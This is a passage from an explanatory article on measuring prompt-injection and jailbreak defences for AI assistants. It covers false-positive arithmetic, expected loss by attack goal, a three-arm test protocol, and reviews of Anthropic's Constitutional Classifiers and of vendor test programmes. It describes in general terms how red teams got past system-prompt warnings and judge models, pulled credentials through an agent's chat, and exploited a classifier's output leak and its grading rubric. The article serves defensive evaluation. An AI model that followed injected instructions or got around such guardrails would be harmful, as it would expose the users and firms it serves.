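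A filter that blocks most of its inputs, including harmless ones, can still get a respectable F1 score. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, a detector from Deepset caught every injection in a set of emails and had an F1 score of 0.78. Its precision was 0.64, so it raised nine false alarms for every 16 attacks it caught. If half the test items were attacks, it wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless ones.

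### When attacks are rare

In most deployments, attacks are a tiny share of the traffic. Suppose a company's assistant receives one million requests a month, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, about what Constellation Network reports for its own product:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
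| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 95 attacks, but they are scattered among about 10,000 alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ is the false positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks. When $\pi$ is very small, the harmless requests dominate the denominator, and even an excellent detection rate makes little difference to precision.

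If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 336 hours a month, the full working time of two people. If the filter blocks automatically instead, nearly 10,000 legitimate requests fail. The filter could also ask users to confirm each flagged action, but NVIDIA's red team warns that people who see too many such requests may start approving risky actions without reviewing them. An alarm that works well in a test could then provide little protection in practice.

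Loosening the threshold to catch 99 attacks at a false positive rate of 4% would add about 30,000 false alarms and catch four more attacks, or 7,500 false alarms for each. If only one in ten of those attacks would have succeeded if missed, the company accepts 75,000 false alarms for each success it prevents. This could still be worthwhile if an attack would be ruinous and a false alarm only delays a reply by a second.

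For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A vendor would have to run more than 31,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show a rate that low, by the rule for zero results given earlier.

Injections appear to be rare on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the Common Crawl archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, the filter in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every seven or eight infected pages it caught.

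The search itself also produced many false matches. It matched 27,860 passages, but only 12,075 (43%) were instructions aimed at an AI system. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. In Google's own scan of Common Crawl, a simple search also turned up mostly harmless text.

The figure of 8 per million is probably too low for the web as a whole, because a keyword search misses attacks with unusual wording. It is also a poor guide to attack rates in email or public chatbots, where attackers can choose their targets. A company can make a better estimate by having people examine a random sample of its own traffic, but the sample has to be very large if attacks are as rare as in the example.

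### Why a lower ASR isn't an equal fall in risk

The expected loss from attacks depends on how often attackers pursue each goal, how often they succeed and how much harm a success causes:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_g n_g\, a_g\, h_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of attempts at goal $g$ in a year, $a_g$ is the true success rate per attempt and $h_g$ is the average harm from a success. A vendor's test estimates only $a_g$, and the headline ASR averages even that over all the goals in the suite.

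Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to have an assistant send a nuisance email, which costs the company $100, and 100 attempts to steal customer records, which costs $100,000. The company can choose between two modules:

| | Success rate, nuisance email | Success rate, stolen records | Overall ASR | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 80% | 10% | 45% | $1,008,000 |
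| Module A | 8% | 10% | 9% | $1,000,800 |
| Module B | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | $508,000 |

Module A's vendor can advertise an 80% reduction in successful attacks, but the module reduces expected loss by less than 1%. Module B reduces successful attacks by only 6% but halves the expected loss.

Estimates of harm are often little better than guesses, and they can change the result a lot. If a theft cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, Module A would cut the loss by 40% and Module B by 28%. This is a good reason for a vendor to publish the ASR for each goal, so that buyers can use their own estimates.

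CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* makes the same recommendation based on a real test. Attacks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The success rate for stealing the files was low, but CAISI argues that the scenario deserves attention because the stakes are high. Attackers often succeeded at another serious goal, running a malicious program. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rates are out of date, but the average would be just as uninformative for a newer model.

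### What real attackers want

Real attacks also pursue different goals from those in a typical suite, which often concentrates on theft and fraud. Khodayari and colleagues used two more sources besides Common Crawl and confirmed 15,387 injections in all. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and an injection could have more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
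| Protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these texts come from website owners who want to keep AI systems away from their content. The texts also rarely work. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases. That peak came from smaller models reading plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. For an assistant that only reads public web pages, a module may have few successful attacks to prevent.

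Google's scan also found mainly pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations and website owners' experiments, although malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither scan covers private email, and an attacker who wants one company's customer records is more likely to email that company than to publish an injection and wait. A suite of data thefts is therefore a reasonable test of an email assistant, but its ASR is weak evidence of the risk in ordinary web browsing.

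Installing the module may also change the number of attempts at each goal. CAISI points out that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. Suppose attackers try to steal records by email 100 times a year and succeed 20% of the time. If a module that scans email lowers that rate to 2%, the company would expect two thefts instead of 20. But attackers may all switch to hiding instructions in shared documents, which the module doesn't scan. If 15% of those attempts succeed, the company would expect 15 thefts, a reduction of 25% instead of 90%.

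Attackers can also react in a way that helps the company. Google notes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits, so some will give up or choose an easier target. The company's loss could then fall by more than the ASR. A test suite can't show which reaction is more common, because its attackers don't decide whether to continue.

### Limits outside the model

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can reach. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that in six months of testing agents, the company's red team kept finding the same weaknesses in those it exploited. Unauthorized people could give the agent instructions, or the agent could run arbitrary code, make unrestricted connections to the internet, or read passwords and access keys.

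The most common protection the testers met was a system prompt warning the model against risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers regularly got past both. Restrictions outside the model caused them more trouble. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Where the company had restricted outgoing connections, they had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

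No single restriction was enough. Even with outgoing connections blocked, the testers could often obtain credentials through the chat because the agent had access to them. NVIDIA recommends keeping lasting credentials out of the agent's reach and using short-lived ones with narrow permissions. It also recommends its own product, OpenShell, among the tools for isolating agents. The article gives no success rates, so it supports limiting access but doesn't show how much each limit helps.

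A score based only on whether the model obeys an injected instruction leaves all this out. In the two-goal example, suppose the company buys neither module and instead removes the assistant's access to customer records. The model still obeys injected instructions as often as before, so a judge that checks only for obedience would still report an ASR of 45%. A judge that checks whether the records were stolen would report 40%, because the nuisance emails still get through. The expected loss falls from $1,008,000 to $8,000.

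The company loses useful work as a result, since the assistant can no longer answer questions about a customer's account. The company could instead let the assistant open only the record of the customer it is serving. A successful attack would then expose one record instead of the whole database, and most of the useful work could continue.

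## A fair test with and without the module

A fair test compares the module with a cheap alternative as well as with the existing system. If a firm can narrow its assistant's access to customer records at almost no cost, it has little reason to buy a module that improves security less. The order of the test's steps also matters, because some are useful only if done before anyone sees results.

### Writing the plan and freezing the system

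The tester first writes down the threat model and the success criterion. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send email to employees, wants a confidential file, and gets up to 50 attempts per goal. An attack succeeds if the file's contents reach an outside address. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rule for combining attempts into one score as part of the definition, so the plan should also state that a goal is lost if any of the 50 attempts succeeds. A tester who settled these points after the test could, even unintentionally, choose whichever definition favoured the module.

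The plan also needs a rule for mishaps, such as a mail server failing mid-run, and should specify the smallest gain that would justify the price. If the tester leaves a dated copy of the plan with someone outside the project, nobody can quietly change it later.

The tester should next record and hold constant everything else that could affect the result: the model version, the system prompt, the tools and permissions, the randomness setting, and the module's own version and threshold. Some hosted models change without notice, so the tester should alternate between the systems throughout the test instead of running the baseline one week and the module the next. The module should run at the threshold the buyer would use, for both attacks and ordinary work. Otherwise the vendor could report security at a strict setting and convenience at a loose one.

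### Three arms

The test needs three arms, the term for the groups compared in a clinical trial. The first is the product as deployed, with every safeguard the firm already has, because a weaker baseline would inflate the module's apparent gain. The second adds the module, and the third instead adds a cheap alternative, such as a hardened system prompt, a free filter or narrower permissions.

A two-arm test can show that the module is better than nothing, but a buyer also needs to know whether it is better than what the firm's own staff could build in an afternoon. If that alternative is also a filter, the tester should set both filters to the same false positive rate.

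### Two rounds of attacks

The first round tests all three arms against the same held-out attacks, which nobody used to build or tune the module. Ideally, someone other than the vendor collects them after the module's version is frozen. This round takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and shows how well the module stops people who copy existing attacks. Sending every attack to every arm also allows a paired comparison.

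In the other round, adaptive attackers work on each arm separately, because attacks built on one system can make another look less vulnerable than it is. Each arm must get the same number of attempts and hours, the same attacker model or equally skilled people, and the same kind of feedback. Attackers must also have full information about the defences in the arm they are attacking. A blocked message counts as an attempt. If people are paid for successes, the rates must be equal across arms, or they will concentrate on the arm that pays best.

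Learning can spoil this comparison. An attacker who tests the baseline before the module already knows tricks that fool the model. The tester can clear an automated attacker's memory between arms. Human attackers will remember what they learned, so the tester should assign them to arms at random or vary the order, with a third of them starting on each arm.

### Judging, ordinary work and publication

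A simple check of the outside mailbox can show whether a file was stolen, and knowing which arm the attack came from wouldn't affect that judgment. For jailbreaks, a person or program has to read the responses, and the module's standard block notice would reveal the arm. The tester can replace each notice with a refusal picked at random from the baseline run, then shuffle the responses before judging. A module that cuts off an answer halfway would still be easy to recognize, so people should also check a sample of labels from each arm.

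Each arm then runs the same legitimate tasks, some with no attack and some with an injection in the data. The tasks should include material that looks suspicious but is harmless, such as a security team's training notes. The tester records completed tasks, delays and computing cost.

Finally, the tester publishes the raw counts, the versions and settings, every run, and the outcome of each goal in each arm. Others can use the logs to check the counts, but the logs also contain working attacks, so the tester may have to restrict who sees them.

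### From counts to a claim

In an invented test of the email assistant, the tester plans 126 goals, each with a different planted file. For six of the goals, the mail server fails during at least one arm's run, so the tester drops those six from all three arms, as the plan requires. The cheap alternative is a hardened prompt written by the firm's own staff.

| | As deployed | With the module | With the hardened prompt |
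|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks that succeeded, of 400 | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Goals lost to adaptive attackers, of 120 | 84 | 48 | 66 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 500 | 460 | 445 | 455 |
| Extra computing cost | – | 18% | 1% |

A vendor would probably advertise the top row, where successes fall 80%, from 60 to 12. Against attackers who adapt, the relative reduction is 43%. Compared with the hardened prompt, it is 27%.

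To calculate an interval for the adaptive result, the tester goes back to the individual goals. Forty goals were lost only without the module, and four only with it. (A filter that merely blocks messages can't cause a theft, so those four presumably reflect luck in the attackers' search.) If $b$ and $c$ are those two counts and $n$ is the number of goals, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are

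$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 30 percentage points, with an interval from 21 to 39. 28 goals were lost only with the hardened prompt and 10 only with the module. That difference is 15 points, with an interval from 5 to 25. Both intervals would be too narrow if many of the goals were variations on one scenario.

The firm can therefore get about half of the module's 30-point gain by rewriting its prompt. What the licence fee buys is the other half, and the price includes ten more failed tasks in every 500 than with the prompt. A claim that the vendor could defend would be:

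In September 2026, attackers tried to steal a planted file by email. They could revise their emails and make up to 50 attempts per goal. They succeeded on 84 of 120 goals without the module and 48 with it (version 4.2, default settings), a drop of 30 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 39). With a hardened system prompt instead of the module, they succeeded on 66. The assistant completed 460 of 500 ordinary tasks without the module and 445 with it. The test covered only file theft by email against one version of one model.

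The vendor could still publish the 80%, provided it said that the figure came from one attempt each with 400 fixed attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has tested its own jailbreak filters in unusual detail, and its results show how hard it is to complete every step. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

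In the automated test, the researchers used jailbreaks to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical weapons. The model alone blocked 14% of the held-out attempts, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. The ASR per attempt therefore fell from 86% to less than 5%, a relative reduction of at least 94%.

This test followed much of the protocol. Both arms used the same protected model, and the 5,681 held-out attempts used techniques and text changes that were not used to expand the training data. The researchers had discarded attacks that failed against a model without safety training. That model wasn't one of the arms, so discarding those attacks didn't bias the comparison the way keeping only attacks that beat the baseline would have.

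The researchers also compared the trained classifiers with an ordinary Claude model prompted in three different ways to act as the classifier. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, caused fewer refusals and used less compute than all three alternatives. The alternatives were easy to set up but took a lot of compute to run. Testing a hardened prompt for the protected model itself would also have been useful.

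The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, apparently including the held-out part, while keeping false positives on other datasets below fixed limits. This probably made the classifiers look slightly better than they are, but it can't explain much of the 81-point gap.

The drawbacks were modest. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and computing cost rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so the increase mainly affected people with a legitimate interest in chemistry.

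The paper's human test is better known, but it involved a different system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

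That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. These attackers never tested the later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, so "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" and "0.38% more refusals" describe different systems. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but someone skimming the abstract could easily miss it.

The human test also had no unprotected arm. The nearest substitute was a replay of a random tenth of the contestants' attack inputs on several systems. The ordinary model, with its usual safety training, failed on about 14% of them, and the model with both prototype classifiers failed on 0.5%. (This 14% is an ASR, whereas the 14% in the automated test was the share of attacks blocked.) The contestants had written these inputs to get past the classifiers, often by changing the meaning of the question, so the replay probably made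 the ordinary model look stronger than it would against attacks written for it.

Human testers found problems that an automated suite could have missed. An implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of text, after the output classifier had flagged a response. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some contestants asked a more innocent question, and others got very long answers that happened to earn points on the rubric. Testing the classifier on its own would not have exposed the implementation error, and the grading problem could be noticed only by reading the winning answers.

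### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports on three newer designs. The older system checked inputs and outputs separately, and attackers had learned to disguise content so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself. The "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The two-stage design sends everything through a small classifier and only suspicious cases to a larger one. The production design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and takes almost no extra compute to run.

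People attacked each design in turn. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | Model protected | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Per million attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
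| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by 73% from the older system to the production design, but the counts are so small that chance is a serious alternative explanation. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt had the same chance of success, the production design would have had at most one of the 14 jailbreaks across both systems about 15% of the time.

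The conditions also changed between tests. The protected model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and the last two designs were tested with four new questions out of eight and a different reward scheme. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model hardly matters, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. That is plausible, but using the same model in every test would have removed the doubt.

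The way attempts are counted can also distort the jailbreak rate. To exclude people who were using their free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A classifier that blocks more readily would push more users over that threshold, which would raise the number of attempts counted and lower the jailbreak rate even if the number of jailbreaks stayed the same. A tester could avoid this by counting every query from users who had registered as attackers.

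The reported savings in computation also depend on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold cut relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. Compared with the older system, the cut is about 29-fold, which is still large. They also compare the production design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But they measured the older system's rate on live traffic at 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The production design refuses more requests than the two designs before it, although some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

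The attackers' skill mattered too. In the bounty programme, nobody found one jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. An honest claim about that system has to include both results.

A separate static test used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. To make the results comparable, the researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. They also combined pairs of classifiers, using the weights that did best on the test set itself, though equal weights did almost as well for the best-performing pair.

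Set against the protocol, the two papers look like this:

| Step | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion set first | Yes, but stricter for people than for automated attacks | Yes |
| Everything else frozen | In the automated test | No: models, questions and rewards changed |
| Baseline and cheap alternative | In the automated test | No unprotected arm for human attackers |
| Held-out attacks | Yes | Yes |
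| Adaptive attacks on each arm, equal budgets | Only on the prototype | On each design, with unequal budgets |
| Judging | Automated rubric, with an unprotected model as reference | The same method |
| Legitimate use | Refusals and computing cost | Refusals and computing cost |
| Publication | Counts, but few attack details | Counts, but few attack details |

The 2025 automated test is strong evidence that the model with classifiers stops far more fixed attacks than the model alone. The human tests show that the protected systems are hard to break, but they don't measure how much the classifiers add to that difficulty, because nobody gave the same people the same time on an unprotected model. That omission is understandable for weapons questions, since an unprotected model might quickly produce dangerous text. A tester who needed the comparison could use harmless stand-in questions both with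 and without the classifiers.

### Independent test programmes

Two testing companies announced programmes for AI security products in 2026. SecureIQLab published its test plan in March, and NSS Labs followed in April. As of early October, neither appears to have released results.

NSS Labs (2026) plans to test "AI Protection Systems", products that sit outside the model and monitor or block what passes through. The methodology covers eight dimensions, including prompt injection, data theft, control of an agent's tools, and performance. The company promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations, although these may come from far fewer distinct attacks. It doesn't let vendors see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

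NSS Labs fits each test to the features the vendor publicly documents, and it doesn't intend to name a winner. This keeps a specialised product from failing tests of things its vendor never claimed it could do. But two products may then be given different tests, and their overall scores won't be comparable. Buyers should look for results on the tests given to both products.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) has 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones that test for false positives. The harmless scenarios are well chosen and include training material about prompt injection, malicious text quoted for analysis, and invoice numbers that resemble passwords. The lab runs each product on the vendor's recommended default settings, combines automated scripts with human attackers, and repeats each test case. The methodology leaves out standalone firewalls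 for AI agents, so it is less useful to a firm mainly worried about a hijacked agent.

In the plan, the "baseline configuration" step refers to the product's default settings. The plan doesn't describe running the application without the product, so the results could rank products against one another but wouldn't show how many attacks the application would resist on its own.

The scoring also mixes protection with record-keeping. For each attack, a product earns 100% for blocking and logging it, 75% for blocking it silently, and 25% for logging it without blocking. If every attack has equal weight, a product that silently blocks all 100 attacks scores 75%, while one that lets 30 through but logs all 100 scores 77.5%. Logs help a security team, but a buyer who mainly wants to prevent theft would prefer the first product and should ask how many attacks each product blocked.

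SecureIQLab planned to start testing in May and publish the results on 20 July. Its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) also tied the results to the Black Hat security conference. The plan allows the dates to change, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong.

The lab has published results from another programme, which tested 12 web firewalls. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports that their prompt-injection scores ranged from 35% to 100%, with nine products scoring 100%. The test can identify weak products but can't distinguish between those nine, and it provides little evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who adapts.

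### Who pays and who takes part

SecureIQLab says it is paying for its AI security test itself and that vendors can't influence the scores. However, it will sell vendors the right to use the results in their marketing, which gives it some reason to produce results they want to advertise. Palo Alto Networks' page *SECUREIQLAB REPORT*, for example, presents the lab's cloud firewall test under the heading "Palo Alto Networks dominates testing". The company's AI security product is among those SecureIQLab considered for the new test.

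Vendors also see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. This is a sensible way to catch installation mistakes, and the lab allows only limited retests for errors it has confirmed. Withdrawal is a greater concern, because a vendor can still ask for it after seeing its results, until the dispute period ends. The lab permits withdrawal only for narrow reasons. A poor score isn't one of them, but the lab can decide for itself that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. If it agrees to a withdrawal after testing, the report lists the product as "Tested, not published". A buyer should count how many products carry that label.

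SecureIQLab wrote its plan to comply with the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, but SecureIQLab alone is responsible for the plan's content. The rules require the lab to treat products equally and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. These are worthwhile protections against favouritism, but they don't guarantee realistic attacks or a proper baseline.

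NSS Labs has a different set of ties. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported the company's white paper on guardrail testing. Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the lead partner for the test programme. NSS Labs invited both vendors and customers to comment on a draft of the methodology. Vendors know how their products work, so their comments can improve a test, but vendors may also steer it towards what their products do well. The April announcement leaves open who pays for each test, and readers should look for that in the results.

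The security company F5 (2026) has published favourable results from SecureIQLab. F5's guardrail blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.4%, in a test with no baseline. Another evaluation did compare results with and without the product. Adding the guardrail to F5's web firewall raised "LLM security effectiveness" from 19% to 97%, which implies 96% fewer unblocked attacks. But web firewalls look mainly for malicious web traffic, so a web firewall alone is a weak baseline for attacks written in ordinary language, and F5 reports no results for a cheap alternative.

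F5's account leaves out who paid for the evaluations and how often the guardrail blocked harmless messages. F5 also supported the NSS Labs paper and appears on SecureIQLab's list for the self-funded test. None of this shows that any score is wrong, but it does mean that "independent" can cover quite different arrangements. A buyer should ask who paid, who chose the settings, and whether the vendor could have kept a bad result private.

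Mindgard has the opposite interest, because it sells the frequent retesting that it says guardrails need. *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in June the company launched GuardBuster, a commercial service that tests guardrails with attackers who adapt over several turns. Mindgard says that guardrails have significant blind spots. A service like this could supply the adaptive round of the protocol, which few buyers can run well themselves. The buyer should insist that the same attackers spend the same effort on all three arms. A report that lists only successful bypasses would show that the module can fail, as nearly every module can, but would not measure whether it helps.

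### Cost, secrecy and weekly updates

The invented test needs up to 18,000 adaptive attempts, 1,200 runs with held-out attacks and 1,500 ordinary tasks. At an assumed 10 cents per run, that is about $2,000, plus the cost of the attacker model. Skilled people cost much more. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the bounty programme described in its 2025 paper, which covered only one arm. For a small purchase, the full protocol could easily cost more than the licence. Vendors are better placed to pay, since one test can inform many customers, and buyers can then check a few of the results.

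It is reasonable to keep the attacks secret, because publishing them helps attackers and a vendor could train its next version on them. But complete secrecy would force readers to trust the tester. As a compromise, the tester can publish the outcome of every goal under a neutral label, together with the technique used, and let an outside auditor read the full logs. Before the test, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack file, which is a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would change if anyone edited them. Once the attacks are no longer needed, the tester can release the file, and readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

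The hardest objection is that the module, the model and the attacks may all change within weeks. SecureIQLab (2026) finished testing cloud firewalls in October 2025 and published the comparison almost five months later, and a filter could go through many updates in that time. An engineering executive at SecureIQLab (2026) has argued that fixed test scripts go out of date before the results appear, while promoting the lab's own automated platform.

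If an old result includes the version tested, the firm can compare it with a later one to see whether protection has improved or slipped. The firm can rerun a small set of known attacks and ordinary tasks after every update, and repeat the adaptive round when the model, the assistant's tools or the module's detection method changes. Each rerun should include the baseline without the module, because a module that was once worth buying may add very little after the developer improves the model's own resistance.

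### A smaller test for a buyer

A buyer with a trial licence, two members of staff and about a week can keep the main features of the protocol:

1. Write one page that names the attacker, the goal, the number of attempts, the success criterion and the smallest gain worth paying for.
2. Set up a test copy of the assistant with planted files and no real data, and record every version and setting.
3. Prepare three arms: the assistant as deployed, the assistant with the module, and the assistant with the best free measure available.
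4. Write 40 goals and let an automated attack tool make up to 20 attempts at each one in each arm, with the order of the arms varied and the tool's memory cleared in between. A member of staff should rework the most promising failures, for the same number of hours in each arm.
5. Count a success only when a planted file gets out, and record the result for each goal in each arm.
6. Run 200 ordinary requests from the firm's own records through each arm, after removing personal details, and have someone read everything that the module blocked.

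The test requires at most 2,400 automated attempts, and the scanners described in the first section can make most of them. The trial agreement should allow the test and let the buyer keep the logs.

A test of this size can detect only large effects. If the module and the baseline differed by 30 points, as in the invented example, about 35 goals would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting the 15-point difference between the module and the hardened prompt would take about 120 goals. If the small test shows no clear difference between the module and the free measure, the module could still be somewhat better, but the buyer has a good reason to try the free measure first and ask the vendor for a larger test.

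The test on ordinary requests has a similar limit. Even if the module blocks none of the 200, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000 requests. The buyer can easily get a more precise estimate by running the module for a few weeks in silent mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through.
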